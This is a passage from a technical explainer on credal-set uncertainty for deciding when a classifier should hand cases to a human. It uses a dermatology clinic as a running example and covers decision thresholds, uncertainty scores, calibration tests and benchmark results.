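This increases with q, so the least favourable distribution is the one that gives the label its lower probability. Answering is at least as good as asking, even in that worst case, when

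lower probability × (1 + κ) − κ ≥ 0

lower probability ≥ κ / (1 + κ)

If a wrong answer loses four times as much as a right one gains, κ is 4 and the bar is 0.8. In Case 1, the lower probability of "benign" is 0.50, so answering would lose 1.5 on average, and the system now asks. It also asks in Case 2, where no label has a lower probability above 0.06. In Case 3, "benign" has a lower probability of 0.95 and an expected gain of 0.75, so the system still acts. It would ask there only if κ were above 19.

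The result is Chow's rule with the lower probability in place of a single estimate. In the earlier example, with a loss of 100 for an error and 5 for abstaining, the threshold is 0.95, which corresponds to a κ of 19.

Interval dominance has no explicit threshold, but it behaves much like the cost rule with a κ of 1, as if a wrong answer did no more harm than a right answer does good. At that κ, the bar is 0.5. If one label's lower probability is above 0.5, every other label's upper probability is below 0.5, so interval dominance acts whenever the cost rule does. With two labels, the two rules are the same apart from ties. With more labels, interval dominance also acts on some answers below the bar, but this may be rare in practice. When Manchingal and colleagues compared the rules on 2,250 prompts to language models, the decisions differed on only 9. A κ of 1 is far too low for a clinic.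 When κ is above 1, the cost rule asks in every case where interval dominance would, so there is no need to run both.

The assumption that asking earns 0 is also questionable, because a good doctor is worth more than that. If asking is worth u on average, the bar becomes (κ + u) / (1 + κ). With κ at 4, a wrong answer is 5 units worse than a right one. On that scale, the earlier cost of 5 per question, against 100 per error, becomes 0.25. For a doctor who is wrong 10% of the time, asking is worth

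0.90 − 0.10 × 4 − 0.25 = 0.25

and the bar rises to 0.85. In Case 1, however, the doctor is wrong 45% of the time, so asking is worth −1.5, exactly the same as answering. The simple rule with a bar of 0.8 sends her the lesion anyway and gains nothing by it.

Relying on the worst case can make the system ask when answering would be better on average. Suppose four networks give benign a probability of 0.95 and the fifth gives it 0.70. The lower probability is 0.70, so at a κ of 4 the system asks. A Bayesian who trusted the five networks equally would use their average, 0.90, and expect to gain 0.5 by answering. Maximin gives up that gain to protect against the fifth network being right. A clinic can reasonably prefer this where errors are hard to reverse, but it should know that κ already accounts for the harm of errors. The opposite rule, Γ-maximax, judges each action by its best case. It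 would be a poor ask trigger, since in Case 2 it would answer "monitor" because one network gives that label 0.91.

### Reducing the set to one number

A rule that returns a list doesn't rank cases by urgency, so a clinic that wants to send its most doubtful lesions to a limited number of reviewers needs a score.

With two labels, the width of the probability range is a natural score because it is the same for both labels. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hüllermeier and others in which width had better theoretical properties and better results than the older measures for two labels. With three or more labels, each label has its own width, and developers have proposed several ways to get a single score.

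The difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set is still widely used as a score, but it depends on where the set lies as well as how wide it is. Suppose there are only two labels, and the probability of benign ranges from 0.40 to 0.60 for one lesion and from 0.80 to 1.00 for another. Both ranges are 0.20 wide, but the entropy difference is 0.03 bits for the first lesion and 0.72 bits for the second. A trigger based on this score would send the second lesion to the doctor rather than the first, even though all of the second lesion's distributions favour benign, while some of the first lesion's favour benign and others favour the other label.

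The generalised Hartley measure counts probability that the set assigns to a group of labels without settling how to divide it. In Case 2 this is the 0.85 that the random-set example assigned to the pair {benign, monitor}. The measure multiplies each such amount m(A), for a group A of |A| labels, by the logarithm of the group's size:

generalised Hartley = sum over all groups A of m(A) × log₂ |A|

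In Case 2 this is 0.85 × log₂ 2 = 0.85 bits. The number of groups grows so quickly that *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) describes the measure as very difficult to apply with more than about five or six labels.

Both measures are also used to split total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Both schemes in *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* take the highest entropy in the set as the total, which is 1.20 bits in Case 2. One takes the Hartley value, 0.85, as epistemic and the remaining 0.35 as aleatoric. The other takes the lowest entropy, 0.53, as aleatoric and the remaining 0.68 as epistemic. In both schemes, the part found by subtraction has no clear meaning of its own.

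*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* avoids remainders by defining each quantity as a distance. With total variation as the distance, epistemic uncertainty is half the largest distance between any two distributions in the set. For a hull, the software only has to compare pairs of networks, and in Case 2 the furthest pair, networks 1 and 5, are 0.85 apart. Total uncertainty is the distance from complete certainty about one label, again in the worst case, and the formula turns out to be very simple:

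total uncertainty = 1 − the highest lower probability

Asking whenever this number is above 1/(1 + κ) is the same as applying the cost rule, which gives the threshold a meaning that a threshold in bits of entropy lacks.

| Score | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the widest range | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Highest minus lowest entropy (bits) | 0 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Generalised Hartley (bits) | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
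| Half the largest distance | 0 | 0.425 | 0 |
| Highest entropy (bits) | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.34 |
| 1 − highest lower probability | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.05 |

The first four scores measure only disagreement, so a trigger based on any of them would treat the even split in Case 1 like the confident answer in Case 3. The highest entropy can't distinguish Case 1 from Case 2. It is also slow to calculate, and *Upper Entropy for 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities* (2026) notes that little work has gone into computing it for large families of credal sets.

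*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* compared the measures on 59 tabular data sets with at most ten labels, using ten random forests (collections of decision trees) for each. For every measure, the software refused the most uncertain cases first and recorded the accuracy on the rest. Accuracy averaged over all refusal rates was 79.5% for the entropy difference, 87.1% for generalised Hartley and 86.8% for half the largest distance. Scoring a test set took about 9 seconds with either of the older measures and 0.004 seconds with the distance measure.

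The measures of total uncertainty did better still, at 88.4% for the highest entropy and 88.6% for the distance-based version. This is expected when the goal is accuracy on the cases the model keeps, because evenly split predictions cause errors whether or not the networks agree. The experiment didn't test whether a person would do better on the refused cases, so it can't show which measure is best for deciding when to ask.

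### Why volume fails with three labels

*Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure for Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier, 2023) shows that volume works as a score for two labels, where the credal set is a line segment and its volume is the width of the range. With three labels, the possible distributions fill a triangle and volume becomes area. The set in Case 2 is a line segment inside that triangle, so its area is zero, the same as for the single points in Cases 1 and 3. A trigger based on area would therefore miss the conflict in Case 2, the clearest in the example.

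Measuring a set's length when it has no area doesn't solve the problem. If one of the five networks' predictions moved slightly off the line, the set would become a thin triangle with an area close to zero, and the score would drop sharply even though the set had grown. Sale and colleagues also considered replacing the flat set with a comparable one of full dimension, but that too can make the score jump when the set barely changes.

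With many labels, volume is also too sensitive to small changes in the set's boundary. Shrinking a set by 5% in every direction reduces its volume by about 10% with three labels and by more than 99% with a hundred. Two methods that produce almost the same credal set could therefore lead to opposite decisions about whether to ask.

### How the ensemble changes the decision

Adding networks to the ensemble can only widen the ranges, so the ensemble's size affects every rule that depends on those ranges. Suppose the networks' probabilities for benign follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average width of the range is about 0.12 with five networks, 0.15 with ten and 0.19 with twenty. If the clinic refers lesions to the doctor when the width exceeds 0.13, going from five networks to ten would send a typical lesion of this kind to the doctor instead of leaving it to the model,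 although the clinic has learned nothing new about the lesion. The standard deviation doesn't grow systematically with the number of networks, so it is a steadier score.

Interval dominance has no threshold to retune, but it is affected in the same way because wider ranges can add labels to its list and never remove them. Manchingal and colleagues measured the effect with adapters, which are small trainable additions to a language model. When they went from two adapters to five, the share of questions on which the rule left only one possible first token (a word or part of a word) fell from 38.6% to 26.6%.

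Adding one faulty network to an ensemble can do more damage than adding several good ones. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* describes a test that added a broken model to an ensemble of ten image classifiers. The broken model gave the same label a probability of 1 for every image, and total uncertainty rose to nearly 1 for almost all of them. The score was slightly lower for the few images where the good models also gave that label some probability, which often meant that they gave the right label less. This reversed the uncertainty ranking, so refusing the images ranked most uncertain made accuracy on the rest worse.

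The same thing happens to the lesions if a sixth network always outputs (0, 1, 0), putting all the probability on monitor. The highest lower probability in Case 1 is then 0.46, for monitor, so total uncertainty is 0.54. In Case 3, where the five good networks are confident, total uncertainty is 0.97. The clinic would now send Case 3 to the doctor before Case 1. That happens to help the patient in Case 3, but the clinic would also send the doctor many ordinary benign lesions.

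Discarding the most extreme output for each case would protect against such a network, but it would also discard the output of a good network that was the only one to recognise a rare melanoma. The outputs for a single lesion aren't enough to tell these situations apart. Checking each network's accuracy on labelled cases before adding it to the ensemble is safer, because that removes broken networks and keeps the disagreement among working ones.

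Even a rule with no threshold depends on how different the developers make the networks. Suppose the average output for a lesion is (0.60, 0.36, 0.04), and the networks vary by up to 0.05 in how they divide probability between benign and monitor. The ranges are 0.55 to 0.65 and 0.31 to 0.41, so the system acts under interval dominance. If a different training recipe made them vary by up to 0.15, the ranges would be 0.45 to 0.75 and 0.21 to 0.51, and the system would ask. Manchingal and colleagues deliberately varied their adapters' sizes, learning rates and training samples. Those choices partly determine when the system asks, as a threshold does elsewhere, but they are harder to inspect and nobody has expressed them as a penalty.

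The cost rule depends on the same choices, because a larger or more varied ensemble has lower minimum probabilities, which makes the system ask more often at the same κ. A threshold of 0.8 gives the intended guarantee only if answers with a lower probability of 0.8 are right at least 80% of the time.

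## Checking that the sets are honest

A clinic can check its lower probabilities against what later happens to its patients. Suppose 200 held-out lesions have a lower probability of at least 0.8, and the model is right on 140. An accuracy of 80% would give 160 on average, with a standard deviation of about 6, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall. Some of the lower probabilities are probably too high, which means their credal sets don't contain the true distribution.

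That count checks only one bound on one group of cases. The broader tests build on calibration, which researchers first developed for single distributions.

### Calibration for one distribution

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies of the outcomes. Mortier, Bengs and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets*, describe three versions of this requirement. Confidence calibration applies only to the top label, so if the top label gets a probability of 0.80, it must be correct for 80% of such lesions. Classwise calibration applies the same requirement to every label separately. Strong calibration applies to the whole output, so among lesions with an output of (0.50, 0.46, 0.04), the correct label must be benign for 50%, monitor for 46% and malignant for 4%.

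The weakest version of calibration can hide a serious fault. Suppose a network labels 500 lesions "benign" and another 500 "malignant", each with 0.80 confidence. If 90% of the benign labels and 70% of the malignant labels are correct, its overall accuracy of 80% matches its confidence, but it is overconfident when it predicts "malignant".

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier shows some calibration error on a limited number of cases. A 2019 test by Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore estimates how much error chance alone would produce, by repeatedly drawing artificial labels from the classifier's own probabilities and computing the calibration error on them. The classifier fails if its error on the real labels is larger than 95% of the simulated errors.

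Passing the check doesn't make the probabilities right for any particular patient. Suppose 1,000 lesions all get the output from Case 3, (0.95, 0.03, 0.02), and 950 turn out to be benign, 30 to need monitoring and 20 to be malignant. The output is perfectly calibrated. But 16 of the 20 cancers could be among 40 pale lesions, whose true chance of malignancy would then be 40%.

### Two requirements for a set

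A credal set gives no single probability to compare with a frequency, so calibration needs a different definition. Mortier and colleagues require the set to contain the true distribution and to be as small as possible.

The second requirement is needed because the set of all distributions always meets the first. That set contains the true distribution for every lesion, but each label's probability ranges from 0 to 1, so a trigger based on it would send every case to the doctor.

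Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions*, combine the two requirements in one score, where lower is better:

score = distance from the true label to the nearest point of the set + λ × imprecision

The imprecision term is the generalised Hartley measure, weighted by λ, which the user chooses. With their usual distance, the first term is minus the logarithm of the true label's upper probability. If the lesion in Case 2 is benign, the distance is 0.15 bits and the imprecision is 0.85 bits. The set of all distributions, which is useless, has a distance of 0 and an imprecision of 1.58 bits. At a λ of 1, the Case 2 set scores 1.00 and the useless set scores 1.58, where lower is better. Below a λ of about 0.2, the useless set scores better. The score also uses one observed label in place of the true distribution, so in Case 1 the even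 split adds a full bit to the set's score, even if that split is exactly right.

### A test with fixed weights

Most data sets have one label per case, which is too little to reveal a case's true distribution. Mortier and colleagues therefore test a weaker property. They call a set calibrated if at least one weighted average of the ensemble's members is calibrated. If p_1 to p_M are the members' outputs, the null hypothesis is that there are weights w_1 to w_M, none negative and adding up to 1, for which

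p_w(x) = w_1 × p_1(x) + … + w_M × p_M(x)

is calibrated. The weights are the same for every case x. The test statistic is the smallest calibration error that any choice of weights gives on the held-out cases, which a numerical search finds.

To see how large that statistic could be by chance, the software picks random weights, treats the resulting average as the truth and draws artificial labels from it. It then computes the calibration error of the same average on those labels. Repeating this many times (100 in the experiments) gives a distribution of errors for calibrated sets. The set being tested fails if its minimum error is above the 95th percentile of that distribution.

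Mortier and colleagues applied the test to six data sets, using two network designs on four of them, for ten combinations in total. They compared single networks, deep ensembles of ten networks, and dropout networks, which switch off random units at prediction time so that one trained network gives ten different outputs.

| Failures out of 10 | Confidence calibration | Classwise calibration |
|---|---|---|
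| Single network | 9 | 9 |
| Dropout, 10% of units off | 6 | 10 |
| Dropout, 60% of units off | 2 | 9 |
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 6 |

Deep ensembles did best, but they still failed the classwise test more often than they passed it. This matters in a clinic, where the expected harm from missing a cancer depends on the probability of one particular label.

Passing the test can also mean very little. With one small network design, the heavy-dropout network passed the confidence test on CIFAR-10 with an accuracy of only 30%. The deep ensemble with the same design also passed, but its plain average had a calibration error of 0.168. The search found weights that reduced this error to 0.015, but they also reduced accuracy from 83% to 76%. The ensemble's pass depends on those weights, so it gives no assurance to a clinic that acts on the plain average.

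### Weights that vary from case to case

A check that weights the networks the same way for every input can reject a set that contains the true probability. Suppose two networks classify lesions as benign or malignant, half the lesions are pale and half are dark, and 30% of each kind are malignant. Network A gives pale lesions a 0.30 chance of malignancy and dark ones 0.05, while network B does the reverse. The set for every lesion contains the true value of 0.30. But any fixed weighting predicts an average of 0.175 across all the lesions, so none is calibrated. Using A for pale lesions and B for dark ones would give calibrated predictions.

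In *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*, Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) let the weights change with the input. Their null hypothesis is that some weights w_1(x) to w_M(x) make the weighted average of the predictions calibrated in the strong sense. More sets can satisfy this hypothesis than if the weights were fixed, so a failure is more informative.

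They also criticise how the older test was run. Random weights tend to give averages near the middle of the set, which distorts the simulated errors. The search for the best weights also used the same cases as the test, so the minimum error came out too small and the test missed real failures.

The new test uses the first of two batches to train a small neural network that outputs weights for each case. The network's training loss combines calibration error with a standard measure of predictive quality, such as the log loss, because many weightings can be calibrated and some are nearly useless. On the second batch, the test compares the calibration error of the average formed with these weights to the errors on artificial labels drawn from that average. In simulations with ten labels and 400 cases per batch, the new test's false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen level. It also missed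 fewer failures than the old test, except with one noisy calibration measure.

On real images, the learned weights got the same verdicts as the plain average. Jürgens and colleagues tested deep ensembles and two kinds of dropout network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 labels. They used two network designs and two calibration measures, which gave 24 comparisons. Both methods failed the same 4 of 12 on CIFAR-10 and the same 8 of 12 on CIFAR-100. In half of the 24, the learned weights had a larger calibration error than the plain average, sometimes only slightly, so the search was not finding the best weights. A failure may therefore be due to a poor search rather than a set that excludes the truth.

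Whether a model passes also depends on the measure. Both deep ensembles on CIFAR-100 passed with a measure based on the log loss and failed with one based on squared differences.

No version of the test can prove that a set contains the true distribution, because calibration is necessary for this but not sufficient. If all five networks gave the 1,000 lesions above the same output, the ensemble would pass both tests, although its sets would exclude the true distribution for every pale lesion. Three "networks" that ignore the photograph and each always give a different label a probability of 1 would also pass, because weighting them by each label's overall share makes their average calibrated, yet their set contains every possible distribution. Jürgens and colleagues give a similar example with two labels.

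### Checking against many human labels

Having many labels per image makes it possible to check directly whether a credal set contains the distribution of those labels. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) did this in *probly*, as part of a benchmark for their Python package of uncertainty methods. On CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 labels per image, the methods whose sets contained the label distribution more often also had wider sets.

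They also tested ensembles of ten on three other collections: microscope images of mouse bone with three labels, MRI scans sorted into two quality levels, and computer-generated shapes with six labels. In the table, width is the average width of the labels' probability ranges.

| Data and method | Coverage of hull | Coverage of box | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse bone, credal ensembling | 3.1% | 3.6% | 0.12 |
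| Mouse bone, credal wrapper | 2.3% | 2.9% | 0.14 |
| Mouse bone, relative likelihood | 3.5% | 4.5% | 0.16 |
| MRI quality, credal ensembling | 26.7% | 26.7% | 0.13 |
| MRI quality, credal wrapper | 23.3% | 23.3% | 0.13 |
| MRI quality, relative likelihood | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0.67 |
| Shapes, credal ensembling | 23.0% | 30.5% | 0.12 |
| Shapes, credal wrapper | 21.3% | 29.6% | 0.12 |
| Shapes, relative likelihood | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.09 |

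These are very low figures for sets that are supposed to contain the truth. The one method with high coverage achieved it with ranges that span two-thirds of the scale. (Credal ensembling and the wrapper train their networks in the same way, so the differences between their rows are probably due to chance.)

Part of the shortfall comes from the check itself. The tolerance is only 0.005, so when every annotator chooses the same label, the set counts as a miss unless some network gives that label about 0.995 or more. Noise in the votes also causes misses, even when the set is centred on the true share. If the true share for one of two labels is 0.70 and the set runs from 0.64 to 0.76, the share observed in 15 votes, about the average for mouse bone, would fall inside the set only 42% of the time. With 51 votes, it would do so about 64% of the time.

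But noise can't explain coverage of 3%. The average of the ten networks differed from the vote shares by about 0.2 in total variation on all three collections, except for one method on the shapes, where it differed by 0.3. A range of about 0.06 on either side is too narrow for errors of that size.

### Coverage case by case

Repeated labels also allow a stricter check of conformal sets. For each image, Hofman and colleagues added up the vote shares of the labels in the set and counted the image as a success if the total was at least 90%. If a lesion gets 60% of its votes for benign, 30% for monitor and 10% for a third label, the set {benign, monitor} succeeds with a total of 90%, while {benign} fails with 60%.

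They set the permitted miss rate at 10%, drew one vote per image as its true label, and repeated the experiment with ten random splits. The table compares the simple score from the section on conformal prediction with adaptive prediction sets (APS), which adds labels in order of probability.

| | Average coverage | Images that meet 90% | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse bone, simple score | 90.0% | 74.2% | 1.46 |
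| Mouse bone, APS | 89.9% | 78.9% | 1.82 |
| MRI quality, simple score | 85.7% | 72.0% | 1.72 |
| MRI quality, APS | 91.7% | 81.0% | 1.81 |
| Shapes, simple score | 89.7% | 60.8% | 1.88 |
| Shapes, APS | 89.3% | 63.6% | 1.91 |

Average coverage was close to 90% nearly everywhere, but between a fifth and two-fifths of the images had individual coverage below 90%. Two other scores gave similar results.

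The MRI rows are worrying for an ask trigger. With two labels, a set that contains both always succeeds. An average of 1.72 labels per set means that at least 72% of the sets had both labels, and those sets account for all of the successes. So none of the single-label sets, where a model would act alone, had 90% of the votes behind it. The averages also imply that the single-label sets contained the drawn label only about 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. The exact figure is unreliable because the collection has only 310 images and the experiment used a small part of them. The result is still an example of good average coverage alongside very poor performance on the cases that the model would keep.

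### Whether votes can stand for the truth

Hofman and colleagues call vote shares a "reasonable proxy" for the true distribution. They treat the annotators as part of the process that produces the data and set aside the annotators' own uncertainty. This works well if the task is to predict what people would call an image. The remaining problems are then how many people vote and who they are. Paid online workers labelled CIFAR-10H, and professional annotators labelled mouse bone.

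Checking coverage against annotators' votes works less well for facts that the annotators can't see, such as the malignancy in Case 3, and the wrong set can then pass. Suppose that 30% of lesions with a certain appearance are malignant. Every dermatologist might sensibly answer "benign" because it is the more probable label, which would make the votes 100% benign. A credal set that contained the true split of 70% benign and 30% malignant would then fail the check, while a set that contained only 100% benign would pass. Votes can also split because some annotators lack training, even when the biopsy result is never in doubt.

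Asking each dermatologist for a probability would help with the first problem. But for a diagnosis, the biopsy results of many similar lesions are a better standard, even though someone has to decide which lesions count as similar.

### When more evidence widens the set

A new source can enlarge a credal set, although people normally expect evidence to reduce uncertainty. Suppose records from two hospitals put the malignancy rate for one type of lesion at 10% and 15%, and the clinic uses the hull of its sources. The range is 0.05 wide, but it grows to 0.30 when a third hospital reports 40%. An extra source can never shrink the hull, just as an extra network in an ensemble can't. If 97 more hospitals reported rates between 10% and 15%, the range would still be 10% to 40%.

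Width in a set of this kind measures disagreement between sources, and the paradox comes from reading it as a measure of missing evidence. More patients from one hospital make that hospital's rate more precise, but a third hospital can reveal variation that the first two happened not to show. In that case, the original range was too narrow from the start.

*Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Chau, Schrab and colleagues, 2025) defends the hull for situations where nobody knows how well each source represents the population. A clinic that does know something about its sources should use that knowledge. The wider range is a useful warning if the third hospital serves patients like the clinic's own, but if that hospital mislabelled its records, the extra width only sends more cases to the doctor. Measuring coverage doesn't distinguish these cases, because adding a source never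 lowers coverage, even when the source is worthless.

The clinic's own records can help, because Chau and colleagues provide a test of whether one distribution lies in the hull of several others, given samples from each. The software uses part of the data to find the mixture of hospitals that best matches the clinic, and the rest to test whether the clinic's patients differ from that mixture. In their simulations, a fixed split usually led to too many false rejections, even with a lot of data, so the share reserved for testing has to shrink as the data grow.

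If the clinic's patients fit a mixture of the first two hospitals, that is a reason to leave out the third. But with few records, the test may have failed to detect a difference.

### A checking procedure

The evidence supports starting with the simplest check and using the others when it fails or leaves doubt.

1. Before training, the clinic sets aside two random batches of labelled cases, one for fitting weights and one for testing. Both should include the hard cases that doctors handled, since easy cases alone would make the sets look better than they are. At a malignancy rate of 2%, the 400 cases used in the simulations would contain only about eight cancers, so a clinic needs far more. A smaller third batch should have biopsy results or many labels per case.

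2. It runs the resampling test on the plain average of the ensemble, with at least two calibration measures. If the average is calibrated, so is the set, because the average belongs to it. If the average fails, the clinic learns case-by-case weights on the first batch and tests them on the second.

3. It repeats the test for groups chosen in advance, such as pale lesions or photographs from one camera, and counts how often answers above the lower-probability bar are right. With 20 groups and a 5% false-alarm rate, one group will fail by chance on average, so a single failure calls for more data from that group.

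4. It records the average width and the share of cases that trigger a question next to every result. A pass with ranges close to 0 to 1 is no achievement.

The sets fail the check if the calibration error is above the simulated 95th percentile, too few right answers are above the bar, or vote shares fall outside the sets. Jürgens and colleagues suggest enlarging the set until it includes a calibrated average. The clinic can do this with a lower likelihood cut-off or a more varied ensemble. If all the networks are overconfident in the same way, it makes sense to correct them first, for example by dividing every score by a constant fitted on the first batch, because otherwise the set may have to be much wider to include a calibrated average.

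The clinic needs a new batch of test cases after each repair, because if it keeps adjusting its sets against the same cases, they will eventually pass by luck. Wider sets also trigger more questions at the old threshold, so the clinic has to choose a new one. If a group has too few cases to test, the safest choice is a fixed rule that sends every case in that group to the doctor, regardless of the set's width.

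## Testing whether the trigger catches the model's errors

Credal sets can pass every check in the previous section and still be useless for choosing which cases to hand over. For example, a model that gives every lesion the same output can be perfectly calibrated, but every lesion then has the same uncertainty, so a trigger can't pick out the likely mistakes. In the standard test of whether uncertainty picks out mistakes, a tester ranks labelled cases by uncertainty, removes the most uncertain ones and measures the model's accuracy on the rest.

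### Ten cases by hand

Suppose a model labels ten lesions and gets seven right. Its uncertainty scores, from highest to lowest, are 0.62, 0.48, 0.41, 0.33, 0.27, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.03, and the wrong answers are the first, third and eighth. The table shows the model's accuracy on the remaining cases as a doctor takes over more of them. An ideal ordering would give her the three wrong answers first. A random ordering would leave the accuracy at 70% on average, however many she takes.

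| Handed over | Answer rate | This ordering | Ideal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70% |
| 1 | 90% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 70% |
| 2 | 80% | 75.0% | 87.5% | 70% |
| 3 | 70% | 85.7% | 100% | 70% |
| 4 | 60% | 83.3% | 100% | 70% |
| 5 | 50% | 80.0% | 100% | 70% |
| 6 | 40% | 75.0% | 100% | 70% |
| 7 | 30% | 66.7% | 100% | 70% |
| 8 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| 9 | 10% | 100% | 100% | 70% |

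A plot of the third column against the answer rate is called an accuracy-rejection curve. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) uses the equivalent risk-coverage curve, which shows the selective risk instead of the accuracy. Papers often reduce the curve to the area under it, which here is the average of the ten rows. The area is 81.3% for this ordering, 93.5% for the ideal one and 70% for a random one, so this ordering achieves about 48% of the possible improvement over a random one.

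The eighth lesion is a confident mistake, like Case 3. The model was right about lesions four to seven, so as the doctor takes those four, the model's accuracy on the remaining lesions falls from 85.7% to 66.7%. The area weights these low answer rates as heavily as the ones a clinic would use. For a clinic whose doctors can take 20% of cases, the relevant row is 80%, where this ordering gives 75% accuracy and the ideal one gives 87.5%.

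Another common summary, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Three wrong and seven right answers make 21 pairs. If the wrong answer has the higher score in 15 of them, the AUROC is 15/21, or about 0.71. The AUROC is 1 when every wrong answer scores higher than every right one, and it averages 0.5 when the scores are random. Testers also use it to measure how well the scores detect out-of-distribution inputs, by comparing unfamiliar images with familiar ones.

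### The ImageNet benchmark

In November 2026, Hofman and colleagues published the *probly* benchmark, which compared a single ordinary network with 23 other methods. All used ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The team ranked images by total uncertainty, or by a substitute for methods without that measure, to test whether the methods caught errors. It ranked images by epistemic uncertainty to test whether the methods recognised unfamiliar ones. The "near" unfamiliar images show objects that resemble the training classes, while the "distant" ones show textures, plants and animals.

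| Method | Errors (area) | Near images (AUROC) | Distant images (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal Bayesian network | 0.934 | 0.800 | 0.823 |
| Credal ensembling | 0.931 | 0.800 | 0.825 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Bayesian network | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Relative likelihood | 0.927 | 0.806 | 0.827 |
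| Evidential classifier (EDL) | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Evidential classifier (PostNet) | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |
| Decalibration | 0.860 | 0.644 | 0.678 |

No method catches errors much better than the single network. The best method, the deep ensemble, improves the area by only 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points of accuracy averaged over all answer rates. Some methods that use credal sets and some that use ordinary distributions beat the single network, so the choice between the two seems to matter little for this task. Both evidential methods do worse than the single network, and decalibration has the lowest score of all 24. Pugnana and colleagues also found no clear winner among 18 methods on 44 data sets, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

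The ensembles used more compute than the single network, taking about 25 hours to train ten networks, compared with about 3 hours for one. But all ten networks started from the same pretrained weights, so they may have disagreed less than fully independent networks would. On CIFAR-10, where the networks started from different random weights, the area was 0.993 for the single network and 0.997 for the deep ensemble.

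Several methods, including relative likelihood and the deep ensemble, are clearly better than the single network on distant images. But even an AUROC of 0.83 can lead to many unnecessary questions. A score with that AUROC might flag 80% of unfamiliar photographs and 30% of familiar ones. The benchmark used equal numbers of each, but in a clinic where 10 photographs in 1,000 are unfamiliar, the doctor would receive 8 of those along with 297 familiar ones.

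Having several outputs is not enough by itself. One kind of ensemble saves compute by sharing a single network and training only ten separate last layers. Its area for errors on ImageNet was 0.902, below the single network's, and its AUROC for distant images on CIFAR-10 was 0.498, no better than chance.

### What the developers of credal methods report

Developers of credal methods mostly test them on unfamiliar images, where the benchmark also found the clearest gains. Wang and colleagues, who created CreDRO, trained ensembles of 20 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on five other image collections. The AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images was 0.906 for an ordinary ensemble, 0.916 for the credal wrapper and 0.925 for CreDRO. The ensembles had the same size and network design, so they needed nearly the same amount of computation.

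CreDRO's training and its use of a credal set each improved the detection of unfamiliar images. When those images were photographs of house numbers, an ordinary ensemble of five networks had an AUROC of 0.924. Training five networks with CreDRO and using the usual mutual-information score raised it to 0.953, and building a credal set from those same networks raised it to 0.966. On photographs of places, the two steps contributed about equally, raising the AUROC from 0.891 to 0.903 and then to 0.916.

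Wang and colleagues tested how well the trigger catches errors on microscope images of lymph node tissue, which the networks classified as tumour or non-tumour. The training images came from three clinics with one make of scanner, and the roughly 256,000 test images came from two other clinics with different scanners. When cases were ranked by the width of the probability range, CreDRO had a better accuracy-rejection curve than an ordinary ensemble. With the group's earlier Credal Deep Ensembles, accuracy fell as more of the "uncertain" cases were removed. The model was right about those cases more often than about the rest, so removing cases at random would have worked better. The comparison left out the simplest baseline, which ranks cases by the entropy of one ordinary network's output and did so well in the *probly* benchmark.

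The results for decalibration are harder to reconcile. Hofman and colleagues found it only slightly worse than ensembles at detecting unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10, but in the *probly* benchmark its AUROC for distant images on the same dataset was 0.600, compared with 0.951 for relative likelihood. Both tests used the same network design, and all five of the method's developers also worked on the benchmark, so a careless or biased reimplementation is unlikely to explain the gap. A clinic should test the method on its own data before relying on it.

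### Better uncertainty or better answers

A more accurate model gets a better curve even if its uncertainty estimates are uninformative. In the ten-case example, a model that classified nine lesions correctly and ranked all ten at random would average an area of 90%, compared with 81.3% for the first model. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe et al., 2022) raised this objection to ensembles. It found that a single larger network could match an ensemble's gains, and that performance on unfamiliar data largely followed from accuracy on familiar data.

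Some of the *probly* results bear on the objection. The relative-likelihood method trains ten networks but takes its answers from the best-fitting one, so the other nine affect only the uncertainty. Its area for errors was 0.927, the same as the single network's. The deep ensemble, which averages all ten networks' answers, reached 0.935. This suggests that most of the ensemble's gain came from better answers rather than better uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues give the same explanation for the ensembles' lead in their active-learning tests on CIFAR-10. For distant images, however, relative likelihood raised the AUROC from 0.779 to 0.827, so there the extra networks do seem to have improved the uncertainty. This evidence is indirect, because the methods also calculate uncertainty differently.

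Wang and colleagues tried to remove the effect of accuracy by rescaling the curve. If A(r) is the accuracy after handing over a share r of the cases, the rescaled value is

[A(r) − A(0)] / [1 − A(0)]

The rescaled accuracy starts at 0 and reaches 1 when no errors remain. CreDRO still scored highest on the tissue images by this measure. But the rescaling favours accurate models, because they have fewer errors to remove. If two models both rank all their errors as more uncertain than their correct predictions, and each hands over its most uncertain 10% of cases, the one with 90% accuracy scores 1 and the one with 70% accuracy scores 0.26.

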